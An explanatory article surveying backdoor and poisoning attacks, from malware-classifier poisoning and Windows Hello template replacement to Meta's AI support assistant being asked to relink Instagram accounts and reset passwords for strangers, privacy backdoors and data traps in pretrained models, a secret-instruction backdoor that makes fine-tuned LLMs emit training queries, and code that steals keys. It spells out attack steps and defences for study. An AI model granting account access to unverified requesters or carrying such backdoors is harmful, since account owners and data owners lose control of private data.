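Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a malware classifier by uploading harmless programs. The attacker first gives these programs the same combination of file properties. Antivirus engines correctly label them harmless, and the classifier learns to treat the combination as a sign of a harmless file. The attacker then gives malware the same properties so that the classifier will pass it. Checking the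 labels doesn't expose the attack, because they are all correct. For this reason, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of similar attacks on image models, counts correctly labelled poison among the most troublesome kinds.

Severi and colleagues chose the properties using SHAP, a method that splits a model's decision into contributions from each property of the file. A positive contribution pushes the model towards "malware" and a negative one towards "harmless". The attacker can combine values that the model has little evidence about, so that a small amount of poison has a large effect. Copying a combination that already occurs in many harmless programs is usually less effective but much harder to detect.

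In one study, researchers poisoned 6,000 of the 600,000 Windows programs in a public training set, or 1%. If an attacker could mark malware by setting any eight of the 2,351 properties the classifier checks, detection of that malware fell from 100% to less than 3%. Most of those properties are hard to edit in a real program, and a realistic attacker could control only 17. With that limit, the classifier still caught 59% of the malware marked with rare values and 83% of the malware marked with a common combination of values.

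They then tried to clean the training data with an isolation forest, which flags data points that are easy to separate from the rest. It removed all 6,000 poisoned files with rare values, along with about 11,000 clean files, and retraining brought detection back to 99%. It found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files with a common combination of values, and detection stayed at about 84%.

The attack also worked on other kinds of file. With 1.5% poison, detection of marked PDFs fell to 21%, and with 2% poison, detection of marked Android apps fell to 43%. But marking a Windows program sometimes damaged it. When the researchers ran samples in a test environment, only 61% to 66% of the marked malware could still do harm. The attacker also has to know which properties the classifier uses, and an antivirus company can keep those secret.

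Severi and colleagues found that stronger triggers were harder to hide, but newer results suggest that attackers can largely avoid this trade-off. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, repeated the attack on Windows files from a 2024 dataset, again with 1% poison. The rare-value trigger succeeded only 16% of the time when they marked harmless files at random, but 99% of the time when they marked harmless files that resembled malware. The isolation forest still caught all of that poison. A trigger made of values that often occur together succeeded just as often, and the isolation forest caught only about 10% of the poison. Utomo and colleagues changed the numbers that describe the files, not the files themselves, so it is uncertain whether working programs could carry these triggers.

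Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, altered real programs to attack two malware detectors that read a file's raw bytes and that their owners update by fine-tuning on new samples. The attacker can see a detector's scores before the update but not its weights. With 1% of the data poisoned, a plain trigger worked about 5% of the time on the first detector. When the researchers also altered the harmless programs to look more like malware to the detector, the average success rate rose to between 65% and 73%, depending on where in the file they made the changes. The same method reached only 14% on the second detector, but a more sophisticated trigger from earlier research worked there 65% of the time by itself and more than 99% of the time when combined with the new method.

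Five or more other antivirus engines flagged only 1% of a sample of the poisoned programs, so nearly all of the files would have kept their "harmless" label. Three standard defences did little to stop the attack. The method from *Fine-Pruning*, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, lowered the attack's success rate on the first detector from 95% to 89%. A defence that tries to isolate poisoned files during training found none of the 320 and cut the detector's accuracy on clean files from 99% to 56%.

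None of these three studies attacked a commercial antivirus product. Antivirus companies can mix uploaded files with their own vetted collections, and they may inspect a suspicious file and also run it to see what it does. A backdoor in one classifier would not necessarily get malware past the other checks.

### Replacing a template outright

An attacker who can write to the template database does not need to poison it gradually. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald of the German company ERNW presented Faceplant, their attack on Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's biometric login for company accounts. Biometric Update reported the presentation in *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business*.

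*Windows Hello for Business*, a post on ERNW's blog Insinuator, describes how an attacker enrols their own face on any Windows computer and extracts the template. On the victim's computer, they put that template into the victim's record, which requires local administrator rights. They can then log in to the company network as the victim by looking into the camera. Face Swap, an attack ERNW had shown in July, could only exchange identifiers between accounts already registered on the same device, according to TechSpot.

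Windows Hello creates a cryptographic key during set-up and ties it to the user's biometric profile. A successful match lets the computer use the key, but the key contains no record of whose face matched. The recognition model works correctly, so retraining it or testing its accuracy would not help.

Faceplant is much simpler than template poisoning, with no coloured glasses or repeated visits, but the attacker must already control the computer as a local administrator. The attack gives them the victim's identity on the company network, which control of one computer would not normally provide. Better protection for the database could stop it. Apple, for example, keeps Face ID templates in a protected part of the device. Such protection would not stop the attack in *Biometric Backdoors*, because there the login system itself writes the attacker's samples into the template.

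## Meta's AI support assistant and the Instagram account takeovers of 2026

Faceplant only works for an attacker who already controls the victim's computer. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts without that control. They asked Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to someone else's account, then reset the password through that address. An email address on file is a credential much like a biometric template, since whoever can read messages sent to it can usually get into the account.

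### An assistant that could reset passwords

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started testing the assistant on Facebook in December 2025. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) presented it alongside a faster way to recover locked accounts. Meta's systems would recognise an owner's usual devices and locations more reliably, and users could record a selfie video to help prove their identity. Recovery had been slow until then. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the blog The CyberSec Guru as saying that the owner of a valuable account could spend weeks going back and forth with an automated ticketing system.

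Meta launched the assistant more widely on March 19, 2026. Meta (2026) said it could act on users' requests, including password resets, on Facebook and "in the future, on Instagram". The company had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with some cases in the US and Canada. On its product page, Meta said the assistant could also change a user's contact information and help them regain access to an account.

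Helping people who are logged out is the risky part, because they haven't shown that they own any account. A user who opens a support chat from inside their account has normally logged in already, but for someone who is locked out, the recovery process has to establish ownership before it changes anything.

### How a takeover worked

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story, based on videos and screenshots that hackers were sharing on the messaging service Telegram. In the version that Krebs on Security and The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* describe, a takeover had five steps:

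1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the owner's home.
2. They requested a password reset for the account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. They asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which was their own.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker typed the code into the chat.
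5. The assistant displayed a button for resetting the password. The attacker chose a new password and logged in.

The mailbox shown in the video was public, and the news site TechCrunch confirmed that the code had arrived there, which gives the video some independent support.

The code in the fourth step works as an identity check only if Instagram sends it to the email address already on file, because the requester then needs access to the owner's mail to enter it correctly. If Instagram sends the code to an address the requester has just supplied, they can read it in their own mail.

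MacRumors (2026) reported that the system sometimes asked for a selfie and that attackers used AI to get past this check. According to The CyberSec Guru, as cited in The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, they fed the victim's public photos into AI video generators. If so, the attack sometimes also defeated a liveness check, but Meta has not confirmed this.

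### The public takeovers and the fix

Many of the targeted accounts had short usernames, which collectors buy. Borecraft's *Instagram’s AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers’ passwords* (2026) names @hey and @jowo among those reportedly stolen in late May. The hackers claimed that their haul was worth more than half a million dollars. On the last weekend of May, pro-Iranian images appeared on the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, and on the account of the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant. 404 Media also listed the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim.

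The Obama White House account, the best-known victim, may not have been hacked through Meta's AI support assistant. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that the hackers had used this method.

Instructions spread across several Telegram channels on Sunday, May 31. Meta discovered the flaw the same day, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The company disabled the tool that day and cancelled the reset links sent through the faulty route. It also put every account that might have been affected behind a mandatory security check. On Monday, spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue.

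The Decoder, relying heavily on The CyberSec Guru, dates an emergency fix to Friday, May 29. Meta's date is more credible because it comes from a formal notice to a state official and fits better with the spread of the instructions on Sunday.

Users were still reporting stolen accounts on Tuesday, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority noted that Esther Crawford, a Meta product director, said she had lost a five-letter username. These reports don't prove that the original flaw was still open, because some owners may only just have noticed an earlier theft, and Meta was sending password reset notices by then. The CyberSec Guru also described a second method that used Facebook's recovery process, and said Meta had not yet fixed it.

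### How many accounts, and since when

US states require companies to report certain losses of personal data, and Maine publishes the reports. The entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that the breach affected 20,225 people, including 30 Maine residents. It dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later.

The total is an upper limit. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose password had been reset through the tool and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Its letter to Nebraska counted 37 users and cautioned that some of them may have been genuine owners recovering their own accounts. Meta said it didn't know whether the intruders had looked at any personal information. They could have read private messages, phone numbers, dates of birth and details of linked accounts.

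Several outlets put the start earlier than April 17. Quartz (2026) and others relayed 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, and The Decoder places the first mention late in that month. Both dates could be correct, since users could have discussed the flaw before anyone used it to steal an account. The evidence suggests that some hackers knew of the method within weeks of the March launch, that the first recorded takeovers date from April 17, and that the number grew quickly once the instructions became public. Thefts in March remain possible, because Meta has not explained how it arrived at April 17 and a search of its logs could have missed earlier cases.

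A daily count of takeovers would show how much harm the publicity did. The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over 44 days, but attackers could equally have taken over most of them in the final weekend.

### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack

Two-factor authentication (2FA) asks for a second proof after the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it helped. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address allowed hackers to complete 2FA, while The Decoder wrote that hackers had bypassed it entirely. CPO Magazine reported that some victims also said it had been bypassed.

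Stronger evidence suggests that 2FA kept the attackers out. Meta told the state authorities that an attacker could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA. The hackers who released the video also said that their method had failed on every account with a second factor, and they had no obvious reason to play down their success. On June 10, Engadget corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) to say that attackers had targeted 2FA-protected accounts with password resets but had not got into them.

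So 2FA stopped the takeover but not the reset request. This probably explains much of the confusion, because an owner with 2FA could receive unexpected reset messages, or find that the old password no longer worked, and reasonably conclude that someone had broken in. Meta's total can't independently show whether any accounts with 2FA were taken over, because it excludes them by definition.

| Check | What passing it shows | What happened |
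|---|---|---|
| Location | The connection seems to come from the owner's area | A VPN was enough to pass |
| Code sent to the new address | The requester can read that mailbox | Attackers used their own mailbox |
| Selfie, in some cases | The face looks like the owner's | AI-generated video reportedly passed |
| Two-factor authentication | The requester has the owner's phone or another second proof | Attackers could not log in |

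### Who or what was at fault

Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It told the states that the fault was a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the address given by the requester matched the one on the account. The system sent a reset link to an unfamiliar address when it should have rejected it.

Critics blame the decision to give a chatbot this power at all. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, objected that the chatbot "had the ability to fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". He advised against connecting a support bot to anything that allows an account takeover in one go. The Next Web argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity first.

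The sequence of events partly supports Meta's position. The attackers made a plain request of the kind the assistant was meant to handle, and they needed no elaborate text to confuse the model. Willison thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. An ordinary web form with the same faulty code would presumably have sent reset links to strangers too.

But Meta's claim is true only if "the tool" means the chat and nothing behind it. The company built a service for people who had not proved who they were, and a single failed comparison was enough for it to give away an account. The bug sent the reset link to the wrong person, and because of the service's design, no later step caught the mistake unless the owner had turned on 2FA.

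The video also differs slightly from Meta's description. In the video, the attacker has the new address linked to the account and then resets the password. Meta describes a reset link going to an address with no connection to the account, and doesn't mention linking. The difference affects the repair, because Meta plans to compare the address with "existing account information" before any reset. If the assistant can add an address first, the attacker's address will already be part of that information and will match. The check would have to cover the linking step as well, or use only addresses that were on file before the chat began.

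Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support staff into handing over accounts. The Next Web itself mentions thieves who bribed phone company employees to get at usernames. These cases weaken the comparison with human agents, and scale is a better argument. Meta advertised replies in under five seconds at any hour, so a single method could keep working on thousands of accounts before an employee noticed a pattern.

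Meta has not released the evidence that would settle the dispute. The most useful evidence would be the instructions it gave the model about checking identity. If Meta told the model to confirm ownership and the model let attackers through anyway, the model failed too, and the tool did not work as intended. If Meta left the check entirely to other software, its account is more convincing. It would also help to know whether anyone could reach the faulty code from the normal recovery page, without the assistant. Chat logs would show how often the assistant refused. In its letter, Meta calls the tool "High Touch Support" and doesn't explain how it relates to the assistant launched in March, although press reports treat them as the same.

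A lawsuit could reveal some of this. Law firms announced they were looking into class actions, but no suit or regulatory penalty over the incident appears to have followed so far. Meta was already defending a separate case brought by Facebook users whom hackers had locked out of their accounts. According to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026), the company argued in June that its terms do not contain the guarantee that the users' breach-of-contract claim relies on. Instagram users who sued could expect a similar defence.

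### Checking identity outside the model

The CyberSec Guru called the attack a case of the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which a program that acts for other people, and has more authority than they do, uses that authority for someone who has no right to it. Meta's assistant could edit Instagram accounts that a stranger could not, so the stranger only had to ask it to make the change. The same problem lets attackers get documents and credentials out of workplace assistants.

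Suppose Ana's bank adds an assistant that can send password reset links. In a careless design, the model takes the account name and the address for the link from the conversation and passes both to the bank's software. A stranger types Ana's name and their own address. The request doesn't show who was typing, and the software accepts it because the assistant has permission to make it.

The bank could instruct the model to make sure that it is talking to Ana. This is better than nothing, but a language model's behaviour varies, and the stranger can try again. If a false story fools the model once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

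1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The odds then get worse for the bank, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it or post it on Telegram.

A safer design lets the model pass only the account name to fixed code, which looks up the address on file and sends the link there. Even if the stranger manipulates the model, the link still goes to Ana. Before changing the address, the code could require confirmation from the old address or from a device Ana has already verified, as The Decoder suggests. The model can explain and start this procedure but cannot skip a step.

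Moving a check out of the model and into fixed code only helps if the check works and covers every route to the account. According to Meta, the check that failed was in ordinary software. But engineers can test fixed code exhaustively. They can try to reset an account with an unfamiliar address and confirm that the code rejects the request every time, whatever the conversation contained. The Instagram attack also offers some evidence for this approach, since 2FA was a separate check at login that the assistant could not waive.

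Account recovery is hardest for an owner who has lost both their mailbox and their phone. A rule that accepts only old addresses and known devices would lock that person out for good, so a recovery service needs some other proof. If the reports about AI-generated videos are right, a selfie video is no longer safe proof on its own. The remaining options, such as a manual review or a waiting period during which the service sends warnings to the old address, bring back some of the delay that Meta built the assistant to remove.

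## Pretrained models altered to capture fine-tuning data

Someone who publishes a pretrained model can tamper with it months before a victim appears, without entering the victim's network. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) introduced a way to steal fine-tuning data like this. The attacker alters a model's weights and uploads the model. When a victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on private records, the training copies some of those records into the weights. If the attacker later obtains the fine-tuned weights, they can extract those records.

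Feng and Tramèr call the alteration a privacy backdoor, because its purpose is to leak training data rather than change the model's answers. An attacker can also make a model leak by planting examples in the victim's data, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers usually curate private data strictly, which keeps outsiders from adding to it.

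### How one unit stores a record

A neural network consists of many small units. Each takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixels of a photo, and calculates

h = ReLU(w · x + b)

Here w is the unit's list of weights, and b is one extra weight called the bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit is active only when w · x + b is above zero.

Training works out how much the error L would change if h changed slightly. Call that number g. While the unit is active, raising a weight by a small amount raises h by that amount times the matching number in x, and raising the bias raises h by the amount itself. The gradients are therefore

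∂L/∂w = g x  and  ∂L/∂b = g

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x, the private record. When the unit is inactive, both gradients are zero and its weights do not change.

The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), updates each parameter by subtracting its gradient times a small number η, the learning rate. One step lowers w by ηgx and b by ηg. The attacker chose the original w and b, so they can calculate both changes from the final values. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, and the attacker doesn't need to know η or g because they cancel out.

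### Why the unit has to switch itself off

Feng and Tramèr took this division from earlier attacks in which the attacker sees every training step. In their scenario, the attacker sees only the finished model, after thousands of steps and several passes through the data. If the unit stayed active, later records would also change its weights, and the division would give a useless blend. The unit therefore has to capture one record and then never activate again. Feng and Tramèr call such a unit a data trap.

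Suppose the trap captures a record x̂. On any other record x, the value that goes into ReLU is now

(w · x + b) − ηg(x̂ · x + 1)

The trap stays shut if, for every record that could follow, the part after the minus sign is at least as large as the part before it. This requires x̂ · x + 1 to be positive, which is certain if the attacker scales all inputs to between 0 and 1. It also requires g to be positive and large.

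Take a trap with weights (−1, 1) and bias −0.5, and a record x = (0.2, 0.8). The starting activation is −0.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the trap is active. If g is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, then ηg is 0.5, and one training step has these effects:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | −1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Second weight | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Bias | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| w · x + b on the same record | 0.1 | −0.74 | −0.84 |

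Dividing the changes in the weights by the change in the bias gives 0.2 and 0.8, which are the record's values. The trap also can no longer be activated by any record with values between 0 and 1, because even the record that produces the highest result, (0, 1), now gives −0.4.

With g = −5, the same step would have raised the activation from 0.1 to 0.94. The trap would have stayed active and kept capturing new records on top of the earlier ones.

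### Why most traps close

The attacker has to make g positive without knowing anything about the record. Suppose Ana's bank wants a model that sorts customers' messages into categories, such as lost cards and mortgages. It downloads the attacker's model and adds a new final layer, whose weights start out random. The attacker has connected the trap to the layers above it through a very large weight. When a message activates the trap, the trap's signal outweighs all others, and the model picks whichever category has the strongest random connection to the trap.

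That category is usually wrong. Training reduces whatever caused a wrong answer, so g is large and positive and the trap shuts. If the category is right, g is negative and the trap stays open.

With C categories, a random choice is right with probability 1/C, so each trap closes with probability 1 − 1/C. An attacker who plants k traps can expect to capture

k(1 − 1/C)

records. For 64 traps and 10 classes, that is 57.6. With 1,000 classes, 99.9% of the traps would close. At one point the paper gives 1 − 1/C as the probability that a trap fails, but the argument requires 1/C. Otherwise only 6.4 of the 64 traps would work, which contradicts the paper's own formula for the yield.

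The formula assumes that each trap catches exactly one record, which depends on the bias. If the bias is too low, no record activates the trap. If it is too high, several records in the same batch (the records processed in one training step) activate it, and the division gives a mixture of them. For D records in batches of B, the share of records that can activate a trap should be above 1/D and far below 1/B.

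In Feng and Tramèr's first experiment, with 10,000 photos in batches of 64, those limits were 0.01% and about 1.6%. Feng and Tramèr chose 0.1%, so ten photos could activate each trap at the start. The trap closes when the first of the ten appears, and the chance that another is in the same batch is about 6%. The range is wide enough that an attacker could set the bias using similar public data. Feng and Tramèr used the private data to set it, but chose loose values to imitate an attacker who has to estimate.

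### The photos and questions they recovered

The first experiment trained a small network with 64 traps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photos in ten classes. After 20 passes through the data, most of the recovered photos were indistinguishable from the originals. The failures came from traps that had stayed open or had caught two photos at once.

Feng and Tramèr then attacked two transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as patches of a photo or word fragments of a sentence, and a simple trap would catch single tokens from many inputs. They therefore marked every token with its position and a code calculated from the whole input. A set of traps, one for each position, then activates on all the tokens of one photo or sentence.

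The attack recovered whole photos from the image transformer, which was fine-tuned to recognise 101 kinds of object. The photos were recognisable but grey and coarse, because the attack stores reduced copies to save space. The text transformer, BERT, was fine-tuned to sort questions into 50 types. The paper lists 16 texts recovered from one run, and 13 contain a complete training question, such as "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" Several have stray words at the end, and one is a jumble of up to four questions.

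The traps lowered the image model's accuracy on the 101 objects from 95.0% to 82.6%. Giving up part of the network to make room for them lowered it to 91.3% on its own. A bank that compared a few downloads would probably choose a different model, though Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could make up the difference by starting with a larger one. Traps that failed to close could also ruin the whole model, so the researchers mostly used fewer traps than classes to limit this risk. They report only runs in which the model survived.

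The attack also assumes that the victim retrains all the weights, is training a classifier, and uses plain SGD. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. A trap in the frozen weights would never change, so it could not store anything. The attacker must also read the final weights, which is easy if the victim publishes the model but not if the victim keeps it on its own servers.

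### Traps in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends out the model, each organisation trains it on its own records, and the server combines the results. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, assume that the server is malicious. The server puts traps in an adapter, a small added part that the organisations train while the rest of the model stays frozen. The attack therefore doesn't require full fine-tuning, and it works on models that generate text.

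Language model developers rarely use plain SGD. They usually use Adam, which bases each step on running averages of earlier gradients, so the total change in a weight no longer shows what one record contributed. To work around this, Shi and colleagues make each trap respond to a narrow range of values instead of everything above a threshold. If only one record ever activates a trap, Adam has no earlier gradients to mix with that record's gradient.

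In the standard test, each organisation went through its 800 records once, and the server had 2,000 traps. If the records fell into the 2,000 ranges at random, about 67% would have a trap to themselves. This is close to the overall recovery rate of 59% to 79% that the researchers report, although the rate for one combination of model and dataset was 53%. The recovered text was nearly word for word with plain SGD but only approximate with a version of Adam, where "a hiatus from her music career" became "several hiatus beside hers music career".

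Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of all the organisations' changes. The malicious server bypasses this protection by sending every organisation except the victim an adapter whose traps almost never activate, so the others contribute almost nothing to the part of the sum that the server needs.

The adapter must use an unusual activation function instead of ReLU, which an organisation might notice if it inspected the adapter. *TriShield* (2026) proposes a defence that doesn't rely on spotting the traps. Each organisation would use 200 to 500 public texts to estimate which weight changes the real task requires, and filter its training accordingly.

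### What an attacker can learn by asking

Most companies that fine-tune a model for their own service give outsiders only black-box access. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is sometimes enough to recover a whole record. The attacker sends inputs that are zero except for one number, and varies that number to find the value at which the trap switches on. That value reveals one weight relative to the bias, and repeating the search for every position in the input reveals the rest. Recovering a CIFAR-10 photo, which has 3,072 numbers, took fewer than 10,000 queries. But the attack needs exact output scores and full control of the input, and the researchers demonstrated it only on a simple network.

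Membership inference is much easier. The attacker builds a unit that only one chosen record can activate. The unit's weights change only if that record is in the fine-tuning data, so the attacker sends the record to the model before and after fine-tuning and checks whether the output changed. Feng and Tramèr report that this test is right 100% of the time. The attacker must already have a copy of the record, and learns only whether the victim used it.

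Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper from the same period that is also called *Privacy Backdoors*, developed a less exact version that needs no special units. The attacker picks a set of target records and trains the model to minimise

α · (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) · (average loss on the targets)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between keeping the model useful and making it wrong about the targets. If the victim's data includes a target, fine-tuning corrects the error, and otherwise most of it remains. This worked well for image models. For language models, Wen and colleagues changed the minus to a plus, so that the model memorised the targets before its release. Fine-tuning then refreshes its memory of the targets in the victim's data, while the others fade.

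The table shows what share of the targets in the training data the attacker could identify while wrongly accusing 1% of the others.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Text with invented personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Text with personal details from a public dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Hospital notes with invented diagnoses | 2.4% | 93.3% |

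A bank would have trouble noticing the change because, after fine-tuning, the altered ImageNet model was 74.79% accurate, compared with 74.95% for the ordinary one. The attack also exposed people who were not on the attacker's list. The rate was about 66% for other records of the same kind as those in the third row.

The figures for text probably overstate the risk to a record that appears only once, because the researchers put each set of personal details into the training data ten times in the main language tests. They also used a small model, with 125 million weights, for most of the text experiments. LoRA gave some protection, reducing the 87.4% to 32.6%. A version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in four bits each reduced it to 4.9%, with some loss of quality.

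### Making a language model repeat its training questions

Membership inference is no use to an attacker who doesn't know what the victim's data looks like. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) extracted unknown text from fine-tuned language models with only black-box access. The attacker in their study is the organisation that publishes the pretrained model.

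Developers usually fine-tune a chatbot on pairs of queries and responses, such as questions from a bank's customers and its staff's replies. Zhang and colleagues' attack recovers the queries, which may contain private details and are often the hardest part of the data to replace. A competitor who had the queries could get new responses from another model.

Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction that contains an opening word, such as "Please". The model learns to reply with a query from its training data that starts with that word, or to reply that it has seen none. At first it can only repeat the attacker's data. But when the bank fine-tunes the model, the bank's queries largely replace the attacker's, and the same instruction makes the model output the bank's queries.

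This works because many training programs make the model predict the queries as well as the responses, so it memorises both. A chatbot normally responds to a message without revealing the memorised queries, but the backdoor makes it reproduce them when given the secret instruction. The researchers compared the words the model was likely to produce after that instruction with the words that followed "Please" in the queries it had memorised. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match, fell from 0.61 without the backdoor to 0.11 with it.

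Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning each on 5,000 examples. An attacker who had to guess the opening words recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. When the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, the figure rose to 94.9%. Larger models generally leaked more. Some leakage occurs without tampering, but much less. In one comparison on a model with 7 billion weights, an attacker using the instruction recovered 9.1% of the queries from an ordinary copy and 39.6% from a backdoored one.

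Guessing the opening words is not very difficult, since the 50 most common ones covered 88.5% of the queries in one dataset and 96.4% in the other. But the attacker asked for 2,000 replies per word, or up to 100,000 for 50 words. A bank that limited how often each customer could use its chatbot would slow the attack considerably.

The bank could also look for the backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training data. When the secret instruction was an ordinary English request, a differently worded request still recovered 26.7% of the queries, which would be a warning sign. The attacker can avoid this by choosing a meaningless phrase instead. The ordinary request then recovered 6.2%, close to the 4.6% from a clean model, while the secret phrase recovered 35.9%. Longer fine-tuning makes the attack work better because it strengthens the model's memory of the private queries.

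### Stealing passwords through the model's code

Fine-tuning data sometimes contains passwords, account numbers or API keys, the codes programs use to log in to online services. A stolen key is useless if even one character is wrong, and the patterns of ordinary language don't help a model predict it. Li, Zhou and colleagues planted keys and similar secrets to test Zhang and colleagues' method, which recovered none of them (*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, 2026).

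Li and colleagues altered the program code that comes with many models, rather than the weights. Malicious code in a download can attack the computer directly, but this code needs no internet connection and sends nothing out. During fine-tuning, it looks for text that resembles a secret, numbers each match, and makes the model memorise the match along with its number. Once the victim puts the model online, the attacker requests the secrets by number, one after another. Each reply includes a check code calculated from the secret, which lets the attacker distinguish a real secret from one the model has made up.

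On three tasks, the attack recovered more than 98% of the planted secrets exactly, even though the victim used LoRA. The model's scores on its real task fell by less than 3%. The success rate depends on how many secrets there are. When the secrets' share of the text rose from 0.37% to 0.68%, the attack recovered only about 67% of them from a model with 3 billion weights.

The code keeps the extra training out of the error figures that developers normally watch, but it makes training 13.8% slower. Four security scanners raised no alerts. In 30 reviews, two AI models described the code as unusual engineering but did not detect the theft. Li and colleagues concede that an expert might find the theft by tracing how data moves through the code.

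### Differential privacy

The best-understood protection against all these attacks is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

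Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. If ε is 0.1, adding Ana's record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from δ, so an attacker who studies the model learns almost nothing about her. If ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so an outcome with a 0.03% chance without her record could have a chance of almost 90% with it.

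At each training step, the standard method, DP-SGD, shrinks any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed limit and adds random noise to the total. The proof of its guarantee assumes the worst case, in which only one record affects a particular weight and the attacker sees every step. Many engineers considered this far too pessimistic for an attacker who sees only the finished model, so they accepted loose guarantees, such as an ε above 8 in one working system that Feng and Tramèr cite.

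A privacy backdoor can cause most of the leakage that a differential privacy guarantee permits. Feng and Tramèr designed a unit that only one record can activate, so that nearly all of that record's gradient falls on a few weights that no other record touches. They then calculated how well an attacker with only black-box access to the finished model could tell whether the record was in the training data. For guarantees between ε = 1 and ε = 8, the leakage was 64% to 73% of the permitted maximum. At ε = 8 it was about 5.8, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 300. The guarantee still holds, because its proof covers any starting weights, but a developer who fine-tunes a stranger's model can't count on the real leakage being much smaller than the guarantee allows.

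Strong privacy guarantees reduce a model's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues applied DP-SGD with ε = 4 to a model they were fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the average share of each extracted query that matched a real one fell from 50.9% to 0.9%, but the model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to 1.2%. At ε = 100, a much looser guarantee, hardly any text leaked, but accuracy was still only 4.6%. Feng and Tramèr's warning about loose guarantees still holds, because the two attacks work differently. Zhang and colleagues' attack relies on ordinary memorisation, which the noise disrupts along with the rest of the learning, whereas the single-record backdoor concentrates a record's influence where the noise hides it least.

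DP-SGD with ε = 4 also reduced the success rate of Li and colleagues' attack to zero, but it erased more than half of what the model had gained from fine-tuning. However, the attack's malicious code runs inside the training process and could switch DP-SGD off.

### Cheaper precautions

Some precautions take less work but stop only particular attacks. Zhang and colleagues' attack depends on the developer training the model to predict queries as well as responses, which is the default in TRL, a widely used fine-tuning program. Training only on the responses should remove most of what the attack needs. It would not stop a data trap, because the trap can store whatever passes through it.

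Wen and colleagues recommend that developers of pretrained models publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Because altering the file changes its checksum, a bank could then tell whether a copy from an unfamiliar uploader matches the original. Checksums don't protect the bank if the original developer is the attacker, as in Zhang and colleagues' scenario.

The most direct defence against Li and colleagues' attack is to refuse to run code that comes with a model, but nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, require running such code. Developers can also delete passwords and keys from the data before fine-tuning, which works however the attacker has altered the model, as long as the developers find them all. Names, diagnoses and customers' questions are harder to delete, because they are often what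 the model is supposed to learn from.

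## Training data planted to make a model reveal private records

Data traps require an attacker who can edit a model's weights before the victim downloads it, but far more people can contribute training data. For example, two hospitals may pool their patients' records to train a shared model, and a chatbot company may train on its users' conversations. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who adds a few false examples to a dataset can learn much more about other people's examples from the finished model. The attacker adds data once, before training, and afterwards can only query the model.

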